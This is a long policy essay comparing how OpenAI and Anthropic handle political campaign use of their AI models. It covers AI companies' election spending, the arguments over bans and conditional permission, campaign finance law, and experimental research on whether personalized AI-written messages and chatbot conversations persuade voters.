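Anthropic gave corporate money to the other side. Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* reports that in February 2026 it donated $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that favors stricter rules, and wrote that it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while governments made AI policy. Anthropic had barred the nonprofit from using the money to influence federal elections, as Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed, though many news reports treated it as campaign money. Anthropic's donations had reached at least $40 million by October, and it's unclear whether the later money carried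 the same restriction.

The restriction allowed ads that come close to campaigning. Public First Action ran one saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking people to call him about AI safeguards. According to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*, the nonprofit also passed at least $5.5 million to allied super PACs, and that money must have come from donors other than Anthropic, whom the nonprofit has not named.

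*AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg article published by NDTV Profit, reports that the Public First network spent more than $63 million on the midterms by its own count, and that 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates had won when the article was published, with two races still uncalled. The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him in the Democratic primary, and he lost despite $15 million in support from Public First.

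Other AI developers and their leaders also spent money on politics:

- **Meta** announced $65 million for two super PACs working on state contests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft have corporate committees that donate to both parties.
- **Elon Musk**, the founder of xAI, spent more than $445 million on the elections, far more than both AI networks combined.
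- **Employees** gave directly to campaigns. By the end of March, people listed as working for Anthropic had given over $880,000 and people listed as working for OpenAI over $300,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*.

Funds linked to Leading the Future paid for text messages, mailers and television ads in 36 congressional races, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. So OpenAI's president helped fund mass texts to voters while his company refused to let campaigns write them with ChatGPT.

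None of this is evidence that OpenAI enforces its rule unevenly. Leading the Future supported candidates of both parties, and a personal gift isn't company policy. But a candidate who has faced a super PAC that an AI executive helped fund may not find it very reassuring that ChatGPT refuses both sides.

The spending can also support the case for a ban. When a company or its leaders have a stake in particular races, candidates have more reason to distrust its judgment about which messages are misleading. This applies at least as much to Anthropic, which gave corporate money to one side of the fight over AI regulation and whose rules now require such judgments. A ban would leave less room for favoritism because the company would have fewer of these judgments to make.

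### People who never agreed

A campaign that uses an assistant has accepted the developer's terms, but the voters who get its messages haven't. OpenAI designs ChatGPT to avoid manipulating "a user", and in this case the user is the campaign, not the voter. The messages also take up voters' time and attention. If 30,000 people each spend five seconds on a text that took ten minutes to write, they spend about 42 hours in total. On this view, a company that profits from the writing shares responsibility for the burden it places on strangers.

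The obvious objection is that nearly all campaigning reaches people who didn't ask for it. Canvassers knock on strangers' doors, and an unknown challenger has to contact voters first. OpenAI's campaign rule also doesn't stop a shop from emailing the same 30,000 people about a sale, so preventing unwanted mail can't be the only reason for the rule. And some recipients benefit from campaign messages. OpenAI itself says that AI can help people take part in civic life across languages and levels of education, and a voter who reads only Spanish may welcome a text she can understand.

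Defenders of a ban can point out that a canvasser spends as much time on a conversation as the voter does, which limits how many doors a campaign can knock on. That is a good reason to treat automated conversations differently from canvassing. It is a weaker reason to refuse every campaign, because a ban would also keep the assistant from writing to supporters who signed up for messages. If the problem is contacting people without their consent, a developer could require campaigns to get it first.

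## The case for serving campaigns that say who they are

In Schreckinger's *The case for more AI in politics* (2023), an interview for Politico, the Republican strategist Eric Wilson proposed that AI companies start by serving campaigns registered with the authorities. He said companies could not stop bad actors by "punishing the good guys". Others have since argued that broad bans block useful civic work and that chatbots help campaigns listen to voters. Refusing campaigns may also be inconsistent, because assistants already write the same kinds of appeals for shops and charities.

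### Political speech

Candidates can't win an election without asking people for votes, and few can run without asking for money. On this view, these requests are among the last kinds of speech a company should refuse to help with. Campaigns also see AI as the latest in a long series of campaign tools. A spokesman for Steve Hilton, the Republican candidate for governor of California in 2026, said it would be "irresponsible not to use every lawful, ethical, and innovative tool" to reach voters, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Race to replace Pelosi enters the AI group chat* (2026).

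A named campaign has more to lose than an anonymous account. Candidates for federal office must report what they raise and spend, and rivals and reporters watch what they publish. In one case described in the same Los Angeles Times article, Scott Wiener, who was running for Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress, launched a chatbot that parodied his opponent, Connie Chan. Pelosi, who had endorsed Chan, publicly criticized it, and Wiener quickly shut it down without an AI company having to decide whether the joke was fair.

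Hilton's own advertising is less reassuring. One of his AI-made ads has a fake version of his rival Xavier Becerra say, "I believe all the things that Newsom believes." The AI disclaimer appears in the last five seconds of a video almost two and a half minutes long. Wilson told Schreckinger in 2023 that legitimate political actors had not used a single deepfake without disclosing it. Hilton's ad technically meets that standard of disclosure, which suggests the standard is low.

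Wiener's chatbot and Hilton's ad were also public, so anyone could criticize them. If a campaign sends 30,000 individualized texts, its rivals may see only a handful. A voter can post a screenshot of an offensive message, but she can't tell whether the campaign promised her neighbor the opposite of what it promised her. Public accountability is therefore weakest for individualized messages, which are also what OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about most.

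### Whether a company may simply decline

The First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies like OpenAI. A printer can turn down a candidate's leaflets, so it isn't obvious why an AI company should have to write a campaign's messages.

The usual reply is that when a few firms supply the tools, a candidate they all refuse is in much the same position as if the law forbade her to use AI, except that no legislature voted on it and she can't challenge it in court. This was a fair description of 2023. Wilson called company policies the "biggest roadblock" to using AI in politics. When Schreckinger asked a version of Meta's Llama 2 for a Biden fundraising email, it refused to help with that "or any other form of political campaigning". Microsoft had just banned political ads from its advertising network.

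The reply is weaker now because Anthropic accepts campaigns and Google has no known rule against writing their emails, so a campaign that ChatGPT turns away can try a competitor. But the campaign can't be sure it will keep access to that competitor's model. Wilson called it "nerve-racking" to build software on a model that might later become off limits, and Rijo counts Anthropic's current policy as its fifth since September 2023.

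AI executives' political spending adds to the complaint. Al Olszewski lost a Republican congressional primary in Montana by 30 points after a super PAC backed by OpenAI's co-founder spent $877,000 on ads that helped his opponent. He told the Los Angeles Times that a grassroots candidate like him couldn't match that spending. OpenAI's rule barred both candidates from using ChatGPT for fundraising texts, but Olszewski, without that outside advertising, presumably needed cheap help more.

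Some election groups want companies to add restrictions. Verified Voting's *Open Letter re AI Elections* (2026) asked AI developers to adopt "Election-Related Use Restrictions", among other measures. The letter is about misuse, such as false information about where and how to vote, so someone could sign it and still want honest campaigns to have access. Harvard's Ash Center published an article warning that "we cannot rely on voluntary actions by private companies to protect our democracy". The article was about disclosure in digital advertising, but its point applies to permitting campaign use as well as banning it, since Anthropic could withdraw permission as freely as it gave it.

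Free-expression groups have been less prominent in this dispute than campaign consultants. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says that The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, was working with the company in April 2026 to review how its models handle free expression, including political conversations. That is a broader subject than whether candidates may use Claude for mass outreach.

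### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic loosened its rules because it thought they blocked too much legitimate work. It had considered a broad ban appropriate while the effects of AI-generated content on democracy were unknown, but by August 2025 users had told it that the ban also hindered policy and civic work. Anthropic still called the risks "prominent" and kept its ban on voter targeting, and it said the revised rules prohibited "misleading or invasive" activity.

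By the following spring, Anthropic was treating some work for candidates as legitimate too. It tested its models on 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, such as "creating campaign content," so a model that refused every campaign would have failed part of the test. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.8% of the time.

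Anthropic's reasons for dropping the targeting ban in October 2026 were different. They concerned translated voter guides and ballot-cure notices, which Shanklin noted the old rule might have blocked. Neither example involves a candidate asking for votes, and *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a summary of the changes by the law firm Marks & Clerk, describes the translation example as work by nonprofits.

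Anthropic could have dealt with both examples by exempting nonpartisan voter information and keeping the rest of the ban. OpenAI's rule, which covers only advocacy, already comes close to this. The examples are good reasons to narrow a ban on targeting, but they don't explain why candidates should benefit from the narrower ban.

But civic help and campaigning overlap in practice. In close races, parties and candidates also contact voters whose ballots are missing signatures, starting with their own supporters. Their notice may be identical to a nonprofit's, and it helps get a vote counted in the same way. An exemption for nonprofits would leave out the voters whom only a campaign contacts.

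The translation example also extends to candidates. A voter who reads only Vietnamese needs to know what the candidates propose as well as when the polls close, and a campaign that sends her its platform in Vietnamese gives her information she couldn't otherwise read. Individualized messages are harder to defend this way. If a campaign knows that a voter rents her home and writes to her only about rents, it has chosen which part of its platform she sees, though she could have read all of it. Anthropic's new rules permit both segmented and individualized messages, but its reasoning supports segmented ones much better, at least when they are written for speakers of different languages.

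Anthropic has also published figures on how rarely people break its election rules. It sampled 250,000 American conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer app, in late September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% violated its election policies, according to Financial Express' *Claude will answer ‘Where do I vote?’ and deliver election results* (2026). In numbers of conversations:

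250,000 × 0.51% = 1,275 about elections or voting

250,000 × 0.002% = 5 in violation

These figures are weak evidence that a broad ban inconveniences many honest people to stop a few dishonest ones. Vendors build their tools on Anthropic's developer platform, not on the consumer app, and a single conversation can produce a message for thousands of people. The ban on targeting was also still in force that week, so any campaign that obeyed it wouldn't appear among the violations. For that reason, we can't infer much from the figures about what campaigns will do now that they have permission.

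### Listening to voters

Campaign professionals in both parties defend chatbots as a way to hear from voters as well as talk to them. Wilson told NPR, in a story KERA News carried, that AI would make campaigns "more interactive, more responsive and more personalized". Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, which works for Democrats, said, "We're listening at a scale that campaigns have never listened at before." Tom Carroll, whose company Convos supplies the technology, compared it to an ideal volunteer who answers within 30 seconds in any language.

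All three have a financial or professional interest in the idea. Santalucia and Carroll sell these services, and Wilson was managing partner of an incubator that invests in Republican campaign technology when he spoke to Politico in 2023. But some critics are competitors. Josh Justice of Peerly, who told NPR that using generative AI to talk to voters is unethical, runs a platform for people to send texts. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which does organizing and fundraising for progressives, warned that a chatbot could give false information or say "some pretty horrific things" in a candidate's voice.

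Jessica Alter, who co-founded the Democratic-aligned nonprofit Tech for Campaigns, has less obvious reason to favor either side. If some voters would rather talk to a chatbot than to a stranger at the door, she asked CBS News, "shouldn't you be listening to them?" But she told NPR that AI shouldn't be used to "rescue channels that people already hate", meaning political texts. These views are consistent if voters get to choose whether to talk to a chatbot. A voter might resent a chatbot that texts her uninvited but welcome one that she opens on a candidate's website, and OpenAI forbids campaigns to build either.

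Ace Parsi, the West Virginia Democrat whose texts led to about 400 conversations, was a reluctant customer who described himself to CBS News as "personally pretty against AI". He phoned voters whom the chatbot had ranked as strongly opposed to him, along with everyone who had expressed concern about the chatbot itself. The tool led him to talk with people he might otherwise have ignored.

Other campaigns may use the same information differently. Convos scores each voter from 0 to 100 on support for the candidate, partly so that campaigns know whom not to contact again. Santalucia said that his firm's agent can also listen "in a persuasive manner", taking what a voter has confided and relating it to the client's cause. A campaign may learn a lot about voters this way without acting on any of their advice.

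Santalucia also expects campaigns to know their districts better than ever, but that depends on who answers. Few of the people Parsi's campaign texted had a conversation with the chatbot, and people willing to discuss politics with a machine may differ from their neighbors. A campaign would learn more about the whole district from a small random poll, although voters couldn't use a poll to get answers to their questions.

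The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders see wider democratic uses for AI. In *AI and the Future of American Politics*, published on Schneier on Security and in The American Prospect, they expect AI in campaigning to make the most difference for challengers in safe seats. They also describe legislators using AI to collect constituents' views, and a Belgian union using it to sort hundreds of emails from members each day. Schneier discussed chatbots that help local candidates engage voters in the Campaign Trend Podcast episode *Bruce Schneier on AI as Democracy's Power Magnifier*.

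Schneier and Sanders's best examples of listening don't require permission for mass outreach. OpenAI already lets campaigns summarize information for internal use, which seems to include sorting the mail they receive. Its ban applies to using the model to write replies. Schneier and Sanders also don't argue for unconditional permission. They warn that AI in politics has "no oversight" and that even mundane tasks can do harm when automated at scale.

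### Shops, charities and candidates

Suppose a food bank wants to ask 30,000 residents for $25 each to feed hungry children, and a ballot-measure committee wants to ask the same people for the same amount to help pass a tax for school meals. The two appeals might use the same facts and even the same sentences. OpenAI's campaign rule bars ChatGPT from writing the committee's appeal but doesn't apply to the food bank's. Anthropic treats political and nonpolitical messages more alike. For example, it forbids fake reviews and political astroturfing in the same clause.

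An election result binds everyone, including people who never received a message, while a bad purchase mostly hurts the buyer. That is a reason to treat campaigns differently, but AI companies already allow some other high-stakes uses under conditions instead of refusing them. Anthropic, for example, lets customers use Claude to recommend medical treatment, provided that a qualified person reviews the recommendation and the patient knows that AI was involved. OpenAI's ban also applies equally to a presidential race and a vote on a library tax, though less depends on the tax vote.

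Campaign messages can inform voters even when they don't change who wins. A renter who learns what each candidate would do about rents is better informed even if the two messages cancel out. The objection that elections are zero-sum misses this benefit because it counts only what candidates gain. Only one candidate can win each seat, so if better messages help two rivals equally, the result stays the same and voters have more to read. Two shops, by contrast, can both gain if customers buy from both. Charities are somewhere in between, because they compete for donors but a generous year can help them all. The zero-sum objection does work against messages that add pressure without adding information, but a developer would struggle to write a rule that separates those messages from informative ones.

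A better reason is that political data is sensitive. A shop that guesses a customer's shoe size wrong does little harm, but a list of people's likely political views could expose them to trouble with an employer or a hostile government. European data protection law gives political opinions special protection, as it does health and religion. Yet charities may hold equally sensitive information about donors' faith or illnesses. This concern also supports limiting which data a campaign may give the model, not banning campaign messages in general. OpenAI's rule seems to forbid even a text that is the same for everyone, which requires only a list of phone numbers.

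American regulators can punish a company for false advertising, but the law leaves voters to judge most false campaign claims. A campaign that sends misleading emails therefore risks mainly bad publicity, and may escape even that if it sends each voter a different message. This is a good reason for an AI company to be stricter about false claims in campaign messages than in sales emails. Its staff would then have to judge whether campaign claims are true, which OpenAI avoids through its ban.

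## Rules between a ban and full permission

A developer that wants to help campaigns with only some work needs a test for what to refuse. OpenAI tests for quantity. Anthropic tested for personal targeting from September 2025 until November 2026, and now tests for deception. A company could also refuse only two-way conversation with voters, although no large developer seems to have published that rule. All four tests block some work that hardly anyone would object to and allow some that many voters would object to.

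### Where to draw the line

OpenAI's focus on quantity is older than its current help article. Kim Malfacini, who helped write the company's rules, told The New York Times that campaigns could use its tools, but "it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow here". *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the interview. OpenAI then revised its rules to prohibit "generating high volumes of campaign materials"; earlier versions had forbidden fundraising emails. The argument for a volume test is that an assistant saves little labor on one speech but an enormous amount on 30,000 individualized messages.

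A ban on personal targeting addresses a different worry, which is what the campaign knows about the recipient. The recipient can't see the data used to tailor her message, and her neighbors can't see the message. A uniform email is close to a public statement, however many copies go out. Anthropic's 2025 rules went slightly further by also forbidding "systematic vote solicitation that could undermine election integrity", without specifying when asking for votes would undermine it.

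The case against two-way conversation is that campaigns have less control over it. Staff can read a text before they send it, but a chatbot writes its reply after the voter has written, so the voter is usually the first person to read it. Voters may also tell a chatbot things they wouldn't put on a form.

Anthropic's current test covers deception of any kind, political or commercial. Anthropic explained in October 2026 that its staff had seen state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run fake accounts and invented news sites. Those cases are a good reason to forbid deception about who is speaking, but they offer little evidence about how candidates who give their real names will behave, because none of the operators gave theirs.

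### Six requests from one candidate

Suppose a candidate for a state legislature asks an assistant for six things. She gives her real name, and everything she wants to say is true. In the table, "unclear" means a reasonable reader of the company's rules could defend either answer.

| Request | Quantity (OpenAI, 2026) | Personal targeting (Anthropic, 2025) | Two-way conversation (hypothetical) | Deception (Anthropic, November 2026) |
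|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fundraising email to her whole list | Unclear, probably no | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same email in eight languages | Unclear, probably no | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Twelve versions for issue groups | No | Unclear, probably no | Yes | Yes |
| A message for each voter from purchased data | No | No | Yes | Unclear, probably yes |
| A chatbot that answers replies | No | Unclear | No | Yes, if it says it is an AI |
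| A ranking of donors by likely gift | Unclear, probably no | Unclear, probably no | Yes | Unclear |

Most of the doubt about what Anthropic's 2025 rule covers comes from the phrase "individual profiles or data". If a subscriber ticked "schools" on the candidate's sign-up form, an email about schools uses data about her, but she supplied it for that purpose. Writing to a voter in her preferred language raises the same problem, as does a chatbot that answers from what the voter has just typed.

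Under the November 2026 rules, the message written from purchased data is the hardest to judge. Business Today reports that misuse of personal data remains forbidden, and Anthropic extends its ban on tracking people's online activities to "analysis of previously collected data". The rules would probably allow a campaign to use an estimate of household income, but not a list of people who had visited a clinic's website. The rule against spam, which is undefined, might also apply because the recipients never signed up.

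It is unclear whether either company allows the donor ranking. OpenAI permits data analysis for campaign operations but forbids assessing which donor should receive which message. A ranking doesn't assign messages, but a campaign would make one mainly to decide whom to ask and for how much. Anthropic forbids scoring people on their "social behavior" without notice or consent, and giving money to a candidate might count as social behavior. In *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026), guidance from March that predates the current rules, Anthropic also tells customers not to have AI agents build profiles of people from protected attributes. A ranking based only on the size and date of past gifts would be safer than one that used age or religion, and a campaign could make it in a spreadsheet without AI.

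### What each test gets wrong

The quantity test blocks the eight translations, which are probably the least objectionable item after the single email. It also blocks a chatbot that a voter opens on the candidate's website to ask about zoning. But it would allow a letter to one wealthy widow that uses everything the campaign could find out about her late husband, because one letter isn't scaled messaging. OpenAI's rules on privacy and exploiting vulnerable people, which are separate from its campaign rule, might prohibit that letter.

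A ban on personal targeting handles the widow's letter better. It doesn't stop a campaign from sending a million people an email with a panicky subject line three times a day, since every copy is the same. It can also block a message in Spanish to voters who asked for Spanish.

If the assistant refused only to converse with voters, it could still do nearly all the candidate's work, including the two requests that depend most on personal data. She could buy a file on every voter, have the assistant write 30,000 different messages from it, and have it rank her donors. But the assistant couldn't reply to a voter who texted back to ask where the next town meeting was.

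The deception test permits the most. Suppose the candidate writes to renters that she will "stand up for tenants" and to landlords that she will "protect property owners". Both statements may be true, and neither group learns what the other heard. Anthropic's ban on misleading information might cover these messages, but somebody would have to see both to notice the problem. The test also blocks some harmless work, mostly because of how messages are labeled. If the candidate's office sends an automated thank-you text written in the first person, the text may "conceal" its artificial origin even though no recipient would care.

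A developer can combine these tests. The candidate's first three requests need little or no data beyond what subscribers can supply, and a person can read every version in a few minutes. The other three depend on personal data or produce more text than anyone will read. The developer could permit the first three outright and attach conditions to the rest.

### Conditions on a permission

Anthropic and OpenAI already grant conditional permission in other fields. Anthropic lets security researchers and life scientists apply for looser safeguards through verification programs. OpenAI grants exceptions to particular partners after reviewing their identity, planned use and safeguards, and may put the terms in writing. Neither company has announced a similar arrangement for campaigns.

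A developer that let campaigns send personalized messages under certain conditions would probably first require proof that they are registered, as Eric Wilson proposed in 2023. Federal candidates register with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes the name and address of each committee's treasurer. A developer could look up the committee and send a code to that address. Google set a similar condition in 2022, when it let only FEC-registered committees join a Gmail pilot that exempted political email from spam filtering. Requiring registration would keep out impostors and give the developer somebody to hold responsible, but it wouldn't stop a registered campaign from lying. It is also harder to apply below the federal level, where records are scattered across state and local offices and a school board candidate may not have to register until she has raised some money.

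Sender disclosure would keep recipients from mistaking which campaign is writing, and AI disclosure would keep them from assuming a person wrote a machine's message. Recipients can roughly check the sender by comparing the name and link in a message with the campaign's website, but they can't tell whether an unlabeled message came from a machine. A vendor could add both notices automatically just before sending, which is safer than asking the model to include them because campaign staff may edit the model's draft.

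Limits on sensitive data would address cases that the deception test misses. A developer or vendor could reject a spreadsheet with columns for health or religion, but would have more trouble with stand-ins, such as a magazine subscription that suggests a person's faith. Anthropic's rules have a similar gap, since they forbid using biometric data to infer political opinions but have no matching clause for shopping records. A simpler condition would limit the campaign to the official registration record and whatever voters told it directly. The vendor holds the list and could check that, and an outside auditor could check the vendor. The drawback of strict limits is that a campaign barred from using ethnicity, or anything close to it, may be unable to work out who would prefer the email in Vietnamese.

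The most useful condition for chatbots may be to limit their answers to material the campaign has approved. When a voter asks about something that material doesn't cover, the chatbot replies that it has no answer and passes the question to staff. This would prevent most invented promises, though a model can still garble a position when paraphrasing it, and an approved document can be false. The vendor can test the chatbot before launch with a few hundred awkward questions. Reporters and rival campaigns can also test it by texting it, which makes a chatbot easier for outsiders to inspect than 30,000 private messages.

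Human sign-off sounds stronger than it is. A small campaign can't read 30,000 individualized messages, but at ten seconds each it could read a random 300 in 50 minutes. What that achieves depends on how common the errors are. If 1% of the messages contain a serious mistake, the chance that the reader finds at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If only one message in a thousand does, the chance falls to

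1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%,

although 30 voters would still receive a bad message. Sampling is therefore good at catching a flawed template or a mislabeled column and poor at catching the odd false claim. The sending platform can record who approved a batch and how long they spent on it. Nobody outside the campaign can confirm that the person read anything. Anthropic's rules for high-risk recommendations require a qualified person to "meaningfully review" each one, and a volunteer who approves hundreds of texts a minute wouldn't meet that standard.

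Opt-outs and volume caps protect voters from too many messages, but both depend on the company that sends them. A developer can count how much text it generates for a customer, but it can't see whether one draft went to 50 people or 500,000, or who has replied "stop". Recipients can test an opt-out by using it, but a cap is harder for them to verify. A cap also helps less than it appears to, because it applies to each campaign separately. If 20 campaigns each respect a limit of two texts a week, a voter on all their lists can get 40 texts a week.

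The remaining condition is an archive of every version sent, with the date, the number of recipients and the group the campaign was targeting. Only this condition would expose the candidate's separate messages to renters and landlords. Google and Meta already keep public libraries of political ads, but publishing individualized messages in full could reveal what the campaign knows about each voter. To limit this, the vendor could remove names, group near-identical texts and publish a list of the data fields used to tailor them. Researchers could check that the archive was complete by recruiting a few hundred voters to forward the messages they received and looking for any that were missing. Campaigns would object that rivals could read their strategy in real time. Delaying publication until after the election would meet that objection, but voters would then learn of a contradiction too late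 to act on it.

Developers could verify little beyond registration and the data that passes through their models. Vendors and sending platforms would have to check most of the other conditions, and they earn more when campaigns send more messages. Imposing all of these conditions would also create paperwork that a presidential campaign's compliance team could handle but a candidate with one employee could not. It would make more sense to scale the conditions to the request, with none for a single email and most for individualized messages.

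### The same terms for every campaign

Once a developer sells to campaigns, it can favor one by charging it less, approving its application sooner or enforcing the rules on it less strictly. Equal access means publishing one set of prices and conditions and applying them to every campaign that qualifies. Price is the easiest part to verify. Enforcement is harder, because a classifier can treat candidates unequally without anyone intending it, for example by blocking one candidate's fundraising text and passing an opponent's similar one. A developer could publish how many campaigns it approved and suspended, by party, and promise to decide appeals within a day or two in the weeks before an election. OpenAI already lets users appeal, but its exceptions for individual partners would be a poor way to admit campaigns, since each exception covers only the partner that gets it.

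Even if a developer offered everyone the same terms, campaigns wouldn't benefit equally. A large campaign might get the same bulk discount as any large business. Vendors also tend to work for only one party, so the best tool for texting voters could be sold only to Democrats or only to Republicans.

American campaign finance law deals with part of this. Corporations may not contribute to candidates for federal office, and under FEC regulations a contribution includes any goods or services that a company provides for less than its "usual and normal charge". The discount counts as the amount of the gift. If a developer normally charges $5,000 for a certain amount of use and bills a congressional campaign $1,000, then

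$5,000 − $1,000 = $4,000

is an in-kind contribution, meaning a gift of goods or services instead of money, and it is illegal for a corporation to make it. A free version of ChatGPT or Claude that is open to everyone doesn't raise this problem, because its usual price is zero.

A discount isn't necessarily legal just because both parties can get it. In 1996 the FEC told CompuServe, an early online service, that it couldn't give free accounts to federal candidates, even on a nonpartisan basis. In 2018 the commission let Microsoft give campaigns extra account security for free because it accepted that the company was acting for commercial reasons in the ordinary course of its business. Free AI credits for candidates look fairly safe if the developer also gives them to new business customers, but they look more like CompuServe's accounts if they're meant to earn political goodwill.

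Some states let corporations contribute to candidates for state office, and companies can generally give unlimited amounts to ballot-measure committees if the parties involved report the contributions. So the same $4,000 discount could be illegal for a candidate for Congress but legal for a committee supporting a library tax.

Federal law also regulates what a developer charges campaigns much more than which campaigns it serves. A developer that sold its model at full price to one party's candidates and refused to sell to the other party's would generally not be making a contribution, just as a consultant who works only for Republicans isn't. A promise to serve every campaign on the same terms would therefore be mostly voluntary.

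## Whether personalized messages persuade more

In 2024, OpenAI was keeping its ban in place until it knew more about personalized persuasion. Researchers have since run several large experiments on it, and most found that tailoring a message to its reader makes it little more persuasive. Having a conversation with the reader adds more, if the reader agrees to talk.

Tailoring helps only if people respond differently to the same message. Suppose a campaign has one message about rents and another about taxes, and half of the voters rent. If the rent message moves renters by 3 points and other voters by 1, and the tax message does the reverse, sending either message to everyone moves voters by 2 points on average, while sending each group the message that suits it moves them by 3. But if the rent message moves everyone by 3 points and the tax message moves everyone by 2, the campaign should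 send everyone the rent message and doesn't need to know who rents. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) notes that some researchers doubt microtargeting for this reason, though it says most scholars accept that it works.

### Campaign contact before chatbots

Ordinary campaign contact changes very few votes in general elections. Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine studies of their own in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*. In most of them, a campaign or advocacy group contacted a random selection of voters by mail, phone, advertising or a visit and did not contact the others. In the earlier experiments, contact within two months of election day moved people's choice of candidate by an average of 0.13 percentage points, though the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 0.29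 points to a gain of 0.55. Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that such contact persuades about one voter in 800, and their most optimistic estimate is one in 175.

Contact long before an election seemed to work better. Its average effect was about 2 points when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect had faded by election day. Campaigns also had more success with ballot measures, where contact moved votes by 3.2 points on average. In primaries the average was 4.5 points, though that estimate is very imprecise. Kalla and Broockman argue that contact has less effect in general elections because most voters follow the party label and have already heard the arguments. A proposed library tax has no party label, so a committee campaigning for one may gain more from a persuasive assistant than a candidate for Congress would.

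In Kalla and Broockman's own studies, canvassers from the organization Working America asked each voter which issue was most urgent for her family, then talked about the candidates' records on that issue. A campaign chatbot can follow much the same script. Although trained people held these personalized conversations face to face, nearly all of the studies found no effect on whom voters supported on election day.

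Working America ran experiments early in the campaign to find out which kinds of voters changed their minds, then concentrated on those voters. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls, experience and intuition, according to a Scholars Strategy Network brief on the research (2017). The method worked only in some elections and takes a lot of money and skill. Still, it suggests that personal data may help a campaign more in deciding whom to contact than what to write. OpenAI forbids campaigns to use its models for either purpose.

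### Matching the message to the reader

Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested tailoring more directly in 2023, using political ads on policy issues. They divided over 5,000 people into four groups, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The targeted group saw the message that earlier tests predicted would work best for their age, gender and party. Another group saw messages chosen at random from the same set, another saw the single message that had done best overall, and a control group got only basic facts. The comparison with the single best message is the most useful, because a competent campaign without personal data would send that message to everybody.

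Targeting had an advantage over the other approaches, but MIT News reported that targeting on one attribute worked as well as targeting on several. David Rand, one of the researchers, said they "didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works", by which he seems to have meant targeting that combines many facts about a person. On this evidence, a campaign gets most of the available benefit from a few messages tailored to different groups.

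Language models then made it possible to write a new message for every reader instead of choosing from a stock of ads. Two research teams published experiments on this in 2024 and came to different conclusions.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, built a website that passed what participants said about themselves to GPT-4, an OpenAI model, which wrote messages tailored to them. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points and the untailored ones by 6.20. The result gives no sign that tailoring helps, but it doesn't show that tailoring backfires either, because a gap that size could easily arise by chance (P = 0.226). Hackenburg and Margetts found the same pattern when they varied the number and type of facts GPT-4 received.

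In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) reported four studies of ads matched to people's personalities and concluded that matching makes ads more effective. They warned of a "manipulation machine" that could exploit people's vulnerabilities without human input.

Simchon and colleagues asked people how persuasive they found an ad, while Hackenburg and Margetts asked people what they thought about the issue. Someone can rate an ad that suits her temperament as persuasive without changing her opinion on the issue.

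The two studies also made different comparisons. Simchon and colleagues compared ads that suited the reader's personality with ads that suited it less well, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts compared tailored messages with general ones. If readers gave a matched ad 6 out of 10, a general ad 5.5 and a mismatched ad 4, matching would appear to add 2 points over the mismatched ad but only half a point over the general ad, which the campaign would otherwise have sent.

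Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, used a similar method to Simchon's and got a similar result. Participants rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages fit their ideology, with a modest standardized effect of 0.18. We would expect liberals to prefer liberal messages to conservative ones, and a campaign that knows a voter's party can already avoid that mismatch.

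The experiments that measured opinions are better evidence about votes, and later findings are mostly consistent with theirs. In two studies on controversial American issues, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, 2025) found that neither customized nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than one generic message. Later studies support their result on customization more strongly than their result on interaction.

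### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest experiments on the subject and published them in Science in December 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They had 76,977 adults in Britain talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. In most cases, the researchers instructed the models to persuade participants, and they compared the results with a control group's, which had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

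A conversation with the model GPT-4o moved opinion by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. This result contradicts Argyle and colleagues' finding on interaction, and is more reliable because it comes from a much larger sample.

Personal data made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave models each participant's starting opinion and their explanation of it. They also trained models on conversations labeled with facts such as age and party, and used a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade a given person. Together these methods added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, or about 5%, and no single method added more than 1 point.

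The table compares this with the other changes the researchers tested. Each figure is the average gain in points on the 100-point scale.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data about the participant | 0.43 |
| Using a model trained with ten times as much computing power | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Having a second model choose the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.32 |
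| Holding a conversation instead of sending a message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

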